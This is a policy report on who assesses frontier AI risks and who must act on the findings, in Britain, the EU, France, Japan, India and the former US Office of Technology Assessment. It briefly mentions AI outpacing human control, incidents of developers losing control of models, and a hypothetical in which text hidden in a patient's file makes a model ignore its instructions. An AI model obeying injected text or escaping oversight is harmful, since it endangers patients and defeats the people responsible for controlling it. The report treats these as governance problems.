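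AISI can also warn the rest of the government. Under the 2023 plan it was to pass its findings to the Central AI Risk Function, as Markson reported, and the function would then have worked out who owned the risk. Finding an owner would have been difficult even with the function in place, because the Home Office leads on terrorism, the health department would deal with an epidemic, and the Cabinet Office now has AI strategy. Each could reasonably expect another to act first, and none has a legal duty to respond to AISI.

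The regulators would not be much help. The Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, but it cannot order changes to an AI model. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority have no obvious reason to open a case, because nobody has yet published illegal content, misused personal data or harmed a bank's customers.

The finding may still reach a minister, but the minister has no specific power to stop the release and can only try to persuade the developer. Persuasion has worked before, and a large company would be foolish to ignore a British warning about biological weapons. It is less likely to work on a foreign developer that plans to publish its model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

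Even a successful negotiation may protect the public only briefly. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models now match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag is similar in biology, a safeguard that the institute negotiates with one American company would protect the public for less than a year before a freely available model could do what that company's model does.

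AISI has a clearer place to send its cyber findings. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, as Transformer noted, and the centre already advises the organisations that would have to defend themselves. When AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, the centre was the obvious recipient, though it cannot block a release either.

### The letter to the prime minister

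AISI's best-documented warning of 2026 concerned loss of control. On 29 November its directors sent Burnham the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that, on the current course, AI's capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

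Burnham acted within a day. He read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs and asked AISI to publish it. Byrne (2026) published his exchange with the committee in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI does good. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

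No American official responded to the US centre's findings in this way in 2026. A tester with the prime minister's attention can evidently change what a government talks about overnight. But developers came under no new obligation, and six days later Reynolds ruled out making independent testing, which is close to Burnham's third guardrail, a legal duty in the UK.

Each step, including publication, also depended on Burnham's choices. A prime minister who disliked the letter could have left it unpublished. Because the letter was a general warning, it did not show what would happen if AISI wanted a company to hold back a particular model.

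### AI in the national risk register

The Cabinet Office compiles a classified assessment of the dangers facing the country and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Most of the register concerns acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate its likelihood and impact, and use the result to plan. Chronic risks are long-running problems that build up gradually, and the register does not score them in this way.

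The 2025 register lists AI as a chronic risk. AI also appears in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which the government published in July 2025 as its first separate assessment of medium- and long-term challenges. A member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all risks under review. He pointed to these documents and to DSIT's own register but did not promise to add such a scenario.

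The classification makes some sense, since British officials would have as much trouble as RAND did estimating how likely an AI disaster is. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon is already listed separately among the acute risks, so planners can prepare for the consequences whatever part AI played.

The drawback is that a chronic risk gives departments no specific event to plan for. If AISI found that a new model made a biological attack much easier, someone would have to notice that the estimate for such attacks, in a different part of the register, needed to change. Nothing in the public arrangements requires anyone to review that estimate after an AISI finding.

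DSIT was the natural lead department for AI, and its register covered the full range of AI risks, from national security to the economy. The Cabinet Office has presumably taken over as lead along with taking on AI strategy, though the July fact sheet does not explicitly assign responsibility for AI risk.

### When a named owner fails

The obvious remedy would be to name a lead department for AI and hold it accountable. Britain had done this for pandemics, which for years ranked near the top of its list of national risks. The health department was the lead, with a mandate, staff, money and a written strategy.

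The public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, concentrating on influenza under a strategy that dated from 2011. Officials had planned more for coping with the effects of a disease than for stopping its spread, and had not properly considered what a lockdown would involve. An exercise in 2016 had exposed serious weaknesses, but much of the resulting work was unfinished when Covid arrived, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away.

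Hallett called a severe pandemic a whole-system civil emergency, meaning one that needs a response from across government, because it closes schools, courts and businesses as well as filling hospitals. The health department could not prepare the other ministries for it, but naming that department as the owner gave everyone else in government a reason to assume it was dealing with the problem and to stop looking at the risk themselves. The Cabinet Office was supposed to coordinate the ministries, but it did not effectively check whether their plans were any good or make them correct the plans.

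She recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office would lead instead, monitor other departments' preparations and take unresolved problems to a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister or a deputy. She also wanted an independent statutory body to advise the government and assess how well it was prepared.

The government replied in January 2025. It agreed that the Cabinet Office should have a stronger role in whole-system emergencies but kept lead departments, arguing that they have the expertise and work with the affected sectors every day. It made no firm commitment to the independent body. The government has a point about expertise, since a coordinating office will never know as much about disease as the health department. But the health department had that expertise before Covid too, and nobody outside it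 had the job of finding the flaws in its plan.

A House of Lords committee anticipated much of this in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. It criticised the government's risk planning as too secretive, too short-sighted and too focused on separate events, neglecting unlikely disasters and failures that spread from one system to another. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government appointed a head of resilience instead, and later extended the period over which it assesses accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, a period in which AI could change a great deal.

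A serious AI emergency would probably be a whole-system emergency in Hallett's sense. A cyberattack that shut down banks and hospitals together, or an engineered virus, would involve as many ministries as a pandemic. Burnham's reorganisation has, perhaps by accident, brought AI closer to the arrangement Hallett recommended. AISI, AI strategy and the national risk register are now in the Cabinet Office, so the department that coordinates emergency planning also employs AISI's testers.

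It has also made her proposal for an independent body more important. The Cabinet Office is supposed to check other departments' work, but on AI it would be checking its own while also trying to spread the technology across the civil service. Burnham's AI committee can demand answers from any minister, but only for as long as he wants it to. It has no basis in statute, and his successor could dissolve it without asking Parliament.

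## The European Union: the AI Office and national authorities

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess the dangers those models pose. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can check their assessments. Britain has no such law, and no American or British testing institute has comparable powers, so the AI Office comes closest to being a legal owner of AI risk assessment. But it has few testers, and it shares oversight with authorities in 27 countries.

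### The developer's duties

The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office can learn about a model that is still in training. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is just as capable.

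A risk is systemic if it comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU through the model's reach or the harm it does to the public. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model against cyberattack. It can show that it complies by following a code of practice, or it can propose another adequate method.

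### What the AI Office can do

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

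Under the access rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may ask for the model's weights, its source code and all the access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so that it can't see which tests they run.

In an urgent case, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if the developer appears to have broken the law. If the developer has followed the rules but its model still looks dangerous, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious, substantiated concern before it can demand new safeguards.

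All of these powers are optional. The Act says the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, so a new frontier model can go on sale in Europe without any public body having tested it.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts can press the AI Office to act. Most are academics, and they serve renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert" (European Commission, *Article 90*). A simple majority of members must vote for the alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*).

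The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks and decide whether to use its powers, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It can close the alert without acting. Even so, unlike the US centre and the British institute, the panel has an official who is legally obliged to consider its warning.

The panel's weakness is that it has no right to examine a model itself, though it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models and on AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's account of the panel's work does not mention any alert.

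### The amendments of July 2026

Six days before enforcement began, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It left the main duties for frontier models unchanged. Most of its changes concern AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models.

The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, requirements for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, including medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the requirements because both the technical standards and the national authorities that would apply them were late.

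The amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks it to act against one of these systems, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses. It must also publish its decisions on violations. Under the articles on evaluating models, a national authority can ask the Commission to investigate a model, but the Commission has no deadline for replying and doesn't have to publish what its testers find.

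### A hospital tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a small European company uses an American frontier model to build a tool that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. The tool is a medical device, and an outside organisation must check it before the company can sell it. Once all the rules apply, the work divides roughly like this:

| Risk | Who assesses it first | Which public body oversees it |
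|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone build a weapon, or escapes its developer's control | The model's developer | AI Office |
| The tool recommends a dangerous dose | The company, then the outside organisation | National medical-device authority |
| The tool exposes patients' records | The hospital and the company | Data protection authority |
| An attacker manipulates the tool | The company, then the outside organisation | Medical-device authority, with cybersecurity officials overseeing the hospital's network |
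| A flaw in the model disrupts many different tools | The developer, if the risk counts as systemic | AI Office, if it learns of the flaw |

The developer must give the company enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits, though it can protect its trade secrets. From August 2028 the two will also need a written agreement on the information and technical access the company requires. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule, which should help a small company negotiating with a very large one. Until August 2028, the outside organisation checks the tool under medical-device law, without the AI Act's extra requirements. The Commission may waive some of those requirements where medical-device law protects patients equally well.

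Suppose the developer updates the model, and the tool starts to recommend adult doses for children. The hospital tells the company, which must report a serious incident to the medical-device authority. The authority can order the company to fix or recall the tool, but it has no power over the model. If the authority suspects that the model caused the error, it can ask the Commission to investigate, and the company can complain directly to the AI Office. The office might reply, usually correctly, that a dosing error in one product is not a systemic risk.

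A flaw that affects forty tools from forty companies would be harder to catch, because each national authority might see only a local fault. An authority that finds a system breaking the rules in other countries too has to tell the Commission and the other member states, but only after it has investigated its own case. The Commission could eventually collect these reports. However, it is not clear under the Act who should compare reports about different tools and look for a common cause.

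The AI Office might not warn the medical-device authority either. If its testers discovered that text hidden in a patient's file could make the model ignore its instructions, the articles on model evaluations would not require them to tell the authority. The developer has to keep its documentation up to date, so the company would probably depend on the developer for the warning.

If the American developer had built the dosing tool itself, the national authority would still oversee it, because the AI Office's new powers over systems exclude regulated products. If a doctor asked ChatGPT about the dose instead, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while the hospital would still answer to national authorities. A separate Commission team would also be involved, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online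 platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, that the two teams connect their risk assessments. She considers this missing connection the main remaining gap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

### Staff and national authorities

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late September the Office's safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article that Uuk cites. That is more than the US centre's roughly 30 staff but less than half the British institute's technical staff, and neither of those bodies has a law to enforce. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have worked for a developer in the past year. This precaution is sensible, but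 it may count against some of the best candidates, since many people learn to test frontier models by working for their developers.

The Commission does not appear to publish a separate budget for the unit. The July amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but they set no amount and leave that decision to the EU's normal budget process.

National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name theirs, including a single point of contact for the public and other governments. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's think tank. More have probably done so since, but there seems to be no newer published count. In a country without a working authority, the hospital's data protection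 and medical-device regulators would still exist, but they might not know which of them should handle a fault in the AI.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

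On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since the Commission has to collect evidence and hear the developer before it can impose a fine.

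The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first real test, and it exposed a problem in the law. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise during development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The New York Times therefore described the incident as a murky area for enforcement. Stan calls one of the two models involved OpenAI's flagship, so the exemption may not have covered both. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

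### Whether legal powers close the gap

There is a good case that the Commission's powers close much of this gap. A developer can turn British testers away, but in the EU a developer with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a €1.5 billion fine for refusing access or ignoring an order. The Commission may rarely need to impose such a fine, because a company that knows it can be compelled has more reason to cooperate. However, a recall would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

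One objection is that the AI Office has conflicting jobs. It belongs to the Commission department that promotes Europe's digital industry, and it invites European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. The July amendments also allow it to run a "sandbox", a supervised setting where companies can develop and test new systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the law as both a response to AI's risks and a way for Europe to lead globally.

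The conflict is real, but it may matter less for frontier models than it appears. Most of their developers are American or Chinese, so strict enforcement would seldom hurt the European companies the office is trying to help. A bigger danger is that the Commission's leaders could hold the office back for economic or diplomatic reasons. The New York Times found that they had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of what it could cost if other countries did not follow.

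The AI Office could do little to resist them. It is legally a "function" of the Commission, not a separate agency, so its testers can't fine a company if the commissioners object. The Act makes the Commission responsible for frontier models, and the Commission can't drop that responsibility without new legislation, but it can reorganise the office that does the work.

The other objection is that the developer, which has an obvious interest in finding its own model safe, still makes the first assessment and may make the only one. Defenders can reply that drug companies run their own clinical trials too, and that a developer knows its model better than any official does. But a regulator generally has to review those trials and approve a new medicine before the company can sell it, whereas a frontier developer needs no such approval. With about 40 people, the AI Office will probably repeat only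 a small share of the assessments it reads.

This second objection is more serious for risk assessment because it would remain even if the AI Office were fully independent. Legislators could answer much of it by requiring the office to test every new frontier model at least once and publish a summary of the results. The workload would be reasonable, since the US centre manages such assessments with fewer people. The AI Office could also borrow testers from national bodies such as France's evaluation institute.

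## France, Japan and India: institutes made up of existing bodies

The French institute, from which the AI Office might borrow testers, employs none itself. Its researchers and engineers work for four older public bodies, which the government linked together in early 2025 instead of founding a new agency. Japan had made much the same choice a year earlier, and India announced a similar arrangement at about the same time as France.

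### France's INESIA

Two offices steer INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) supports French companies. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists the institute's four members as ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, which does computer science research; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team that helps regulators analyse digital services.

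INESIA's mission was to bring together national bodies already working in the field, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The Cour des comptes, France's state auditor, noted in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that INESIA had not required a new legal entity. That saved time, but an institute without legal personality cannot hire people, hold a budget or sign a contract with a developer, so one of its members or a ministry has to do these things for it.

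*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a paper from the think tank Institut Montaigne, argued for a single French authority that would evaluate the most advanced AI and help companies manage its risks. As a first step, it called for an evaluation centre to be set up in 2024. France took a similar step a year late and has not set up the authority.

France 2030, a national investment programme, had set aside €36 million for evaluating and securing AI models, including the creation of INESIA. The auditors found that by 30 June 2025 the government had not chosen a body to manage the money and had committed none of it. The budgets of the six other projects in the same part of the AI strategy, all older, had been fully committed. The auditors did not blame the delay on the lack of a legal entity, and five months is a short time in public finance. Still, a network has to decide which member gets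 the money, a step that a single agency does not need.

In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, also under France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). It is unclear whether the €13.5 million is part of the €36 million. Inria runs the programme as the state's agency for digital research, so one member of the institute controls the programme's money.

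INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), almost two years after the government announced the institute. ANSSI's account lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, the sensitive biological and chemical knowledge that models share, and the positions models take on narratives in public debate. This range is wider than the NSA's task under the US order, which covers only cyber. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the cyber work.

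On the same day, those three bodies and the data protection authority, CNIL, released PANAME, a free tool that attacks a model to check whether it has memorised personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). CNIL is not a member of INESIA, so the members can evidently work with a regulator outside the network on a shared problem.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

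Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), set up in February 2024, has a director, a secretariat and its own publications. The secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Slides that J-AISI (2026) published in July show a council and a steering committee above the secretariat. The council, led by the Cabinet Office, reviews government policy on AI safety, and the steering committee, chaired by J-AISI's director, assesses the projects. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. Five technical organisations, including the IPA, also take part.

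Japan's institute, J-AISI, had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report put the British institute's staff at about 200. J-AISI blames its recruitment problems on a general shortage of AI experts and on the employment terms of civil servants. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

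Japan's 2025 AI law, which came fully into force that September, promotes the development and use of AI and sets no penalties for companies. It also created an AI strategy headquarters in the cabinet, led by the prime minister and including all ministers. The law did not establish J-AISI, so the institute still has no statutory basis. But the basic plan that the cabinet adopted under the law in December 2025 called for roughly doubling J-AISI's staff immediately and for technical evaluation of AI models. Because the plan is a cabinet decision, a later cabinet could reverse it just as easily.

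The law does give J-AISI's findings one possible use. According to briefing slides from Japan's foreign press centre (FPCJ, 2025), the government's tasks include analysing cases where AI has infringed people's rights and considering countermeasures. J-AISI plans to give technical support to such investigations, for example into deepfakes and copyright. But these investigations begin after someone has been harmed, whereas a frontier model should be assessed before its release.

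Most of J-AISI's output helps companies test and manage their own AI. It has published guides to evaluating AI and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released a free testing tool based on those guides, and in 2026 it added a handbook on responding to AI incidents and a guide for chief AI officers. It also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025.

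The closest J-AISI has come to publishing model tests is in joint exercises with other countries' institutes. Reports on two of these, which covered AI agents and tests in different languages, came out in 2025. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. In March 2026 J-AISI still listed developing its own ability to evaluate AI, including the misuse of frontier models, among its plans. By July it had reorganised its secretariat from six teams into three, one of them for evaluation and research.

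### India's hub and spokes

India's IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also pays for computing power and start-ups. A small hub coordinates research by universities and other partners. The mission's early safety projects covered subjects such as deepfake detection and bias, which matter a great deal in a country of many languages but are very different from testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

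India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, and the international network of safety institutes met there. J-AISI's July slides do not list India among the network's ten members.

### Who orders, pays, signs and responds

| | France | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order an assessment | SGDSN and DGE, which steer the programme | The Cabinet Office's council through policy, and the steering committee through projects | The IT ministry, through the IndiaAI Mission |
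| Whose budget pays | The members' own budgets, plus France 2030 | Probably the IPA's for the secretariat, and the partners' for their own work | The IndiaAI Mission's |
| Who signs the result | The members that did the work | J-AISI for its guides, ministries for official guidelines | Probably the hub or the partner that did the work |
| Who must respond | Nobody specified | Nobody specified for a test of a frontier model | Nobody specified |

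In all three countries, those who can order an assessment can direct only the public bodies involved. They can ask the institute to test a model, but the institute's own mandate does not require developers to hand over unreleased models.

When three bodies sign a report, as they did for the cyber work of France's INESIA, each can vouch for its part, but a minister who wants to know whether a particular model is safe has no single official to ask. Japan does better because J-AISI's director can speak for the institute. But two ministries issue the country's AI guidelines for business, and J-AISI only helps run the group that updates them.

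France has one advantage over Japan and India in getting a response to its findings. INESIA's work supports the application of the EU's AI Act, so a French finding could reach the AI Office, which can compel a developer to cooperate. However, INESIA's arrangements do not require the AI Office to reply.

### The comparative study of November 2026

Many other countries have also made more progress in creating institutions than in testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared 24 countries, including France, Japan and India. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The report's writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, although one of its three co-leads works at the University of Cambridge.

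The study covers six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation, including laws and regulators
- technical evaluation and safety research
- verification that developers keep their safety commitments
- monitoring of risks and response to incidents
- accountability, including for AI agents and open models
- international cooperation, training and public participation

The researchers divided these into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions, which they answered from public information. They graded each country on each indicator from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. The grades depend on whether a country has certain key arrangements and has used them, so having many minor arrangements cannot make up for missing a key one. They did not combine the grades into country totals or a ranking. They describe a grade of S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

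| Indicator | Countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Red-teaming and testing of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
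| Clear boundaries of responsibility | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Institutions and organisation was the most developed dimension, ahead of technical evaluation, verification and accountability. This is plausible, since a government can create a coordinating body with an announcement but needs years to train a good team of testers.

The grades are much less useful for judging a particular institute. One question is whether a country has a national AI safety institute or an equivalent. Britain, which has a large staff of testers, and France, whose network had not yet published any work, would presumably both get a "yes". The study's cut-off date was 31 August 2026, so it could not cover INESIA's December publications.

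France also gets credit for EU regulations, although the AI Office enforces the rules for frontier models. The researchers accepted both safety institute reports and developers' own model documentation as evidence of red-teaming. A country's grade can therefore improve when a company there publishes its tests, even if no public body has checked them.

Secrecy can distort the results in the other direction, because a government that tests models in secret may get a lower grade than one that tests less and publishes everything. The researchers warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists. In its comparison by income, the study groups India with Egypt and Ethiopia. That group was especially weak in technical evaluation, but an average of three such different countries is a poor guide to India.

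### Speed, expertise and cost

Supporters of networks can point out that they let a government set up an institute quickly, staff it with people who already know the work and avoid paying for a new bureaucracy.

The claim about expertise holds up best. LNE (2025) says it has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations. ANSSI has an understanding of real cyberattacks that a new AI agency would take years to develop. Its report with Inria and PEReN is the kind of joint work a network is supposed to produce. Two members of a network could also provide the independent second check that Landau valued by testing the same model separately instead of writing one report together.

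Networks seem quick to set up but have been slow to produce assessments. INESIA took almost two years to publish its first work, though it may have briefed ministers privately before then. J-AISI published useful guides within its first year, but two years after its creation it was still planning its own capacity to evaluate models. The US centre, by contrast, assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days.

The best evidence that J-AISI's structure is part of the problem is its own account. It says that, as a "virtual organization", it has to follow its partners' different rules for handling information, and that these rules and its several layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. The different rules are a particular handicap in testing frontier models, because a developer that shares an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can see it.

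Building an institute from existing bodies saves some money, but less than it appears to. France has set aside €36 million, about half of what the British institute receives in a single year, but that figure leaves out the salaries of the members' staff, who would otherwise be doing other work. The French auditors' review doesn't show whether the arrangement is good value, because it appeared a year before INESIA published anything. Japan's cabinet decided to double J-AISI's staff, which suggests that ministers thought the original institute was too small for the job.

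The members' other duties may become the bigger problem in a crisis. If an AI-assisted attack hit French hospitals, ANSSI would need its best people to help the hospitals recover, just when ministers most wanted to know what the model behind the attack could do next. A separate agency could keep its testers working on that question, but a network can do so only if its members have agreed beforehand which staff they will not call back.

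## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

A separate agency can keep its staff on one task, but it also has its own budget line, which a legislature can delete. The US Congress eliminated funding for its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in this way in 1995. OTA was a futures office, a public body that studies long-term developments or speaks for future generations. Its job was to tell Congress early what good and bad effects new technologies might have. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to reopen it, and the law that created it is still in force.

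### How the office worked

In the 1960s, congressional committees often got technical advice on a programme from the scientists who had designed it and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Senator Edward Bartlett complained about this in 1963. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave Congress its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the rules it worked under.

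A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with three members from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed a director, who served for up to six years and had no vote.

OTA could begin an assessment only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director proposed one after consulting the board. A chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members had no right to request one. OTA's staff then brought together a panel of outside experts and interested groups, including people with opposing views, and hired contractors for specialised work. The report set out Congress's options without recommending one. A full study often took 18 months or more, though staff also gave briefings and testified at hearings.

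OTA had most of what an assessor needs: a statutory mandate, expert staff, a budget and a duty to give its findings to the committees. Its access was more limited. Federal agencies had to supply information on request, and its board could issue subpoenas, but the act barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. Under the same rules today, it could review other people's tests of a frontier AI model but not run its own. Nobody had to respond to its findings, because the act treated them only as "one factor" in Congress's decisions.

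Congress gave OTA $2 million in fiscal 1974 and about $22 million in fiscal 1995, although its inflation-adjusted budget peaked in 1992. From 1985 the law limited it to 143 employees, and it also used many contractors. Over two decades it produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

Despite its board's political balance, OTA was not trusted at first. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Board members also had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and choosing the panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept OTA out of party disputes as far as he could.

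### The missile defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles. OTA published a sceptical paper on it the next year. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said in 2016 that OTA had found it "pretty clear" that the technology would not work as claimed.

The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of trying to discredit the programme, and experts from the programme's office questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised the paper and advised him to stand by it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

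The United States still had no such shield when OTA closed 11 years later. This supports the paper's judgement, although the end of the Cold War had also weakened the case for building one. The episode also shows why OTA's independence from the executive mattered. The Pentagon could only make a request of OTA in 1984, whereas White House officials could tell the US AI testing centre to pause its reports in 2026.

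OTA's influence on legislation is harder to prove. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on its board, told the Senate that OTA studies of pneumonia vaccines and Pap smears had led Congress to have Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, pay for both. He also said that an OTA study of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration had saved $368 million (Congressional Record, 20 July 1995). That sum would have funded OTA at its final budget for almost 17 years. But Grassley was trying to save the office at the time, and nobody can know what Congress would have done without the studies.

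### The votes of 1995

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and looked for savings in Congress's own budget first. Representative Ron Packard's subcommittee wrote the House bill to fund Congress for fiscal 1996, which contained no money for OTA.

Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, proposed restoring the money. Amo Houghton, a Republican, offered a cheaper version that would give OTA $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The House preferred Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, but then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats said the Republican leadership had ignored two Democratic members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to cancel the result. The House voted again and approved the $15 million by 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote*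 (1995).

The Senate's bill also closed OTA. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, proposed giving it $15 million through small cuts to other congressional bodies. The Senate rejected his proposal by 54 to 45 on 20 July, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to end OTA, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported.

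Their agreement provided $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, including severance pay, according to the Congressional Record of 6 September 1995. The Congressional Research Service later put the closing budget at $3.6 million. President Clinton vetoed the bill only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before it had dealt with the rest of the budget, and he later signed an identical one.

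### Why Congress closed it

Packard mainly argued that OTA was duplicative because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Grassley replied that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% of the GAO's, and that the GAO relied on OTA for technical material. Later events support Grassley. The GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, which suggests that it was not already doing OTA's work in 1995.

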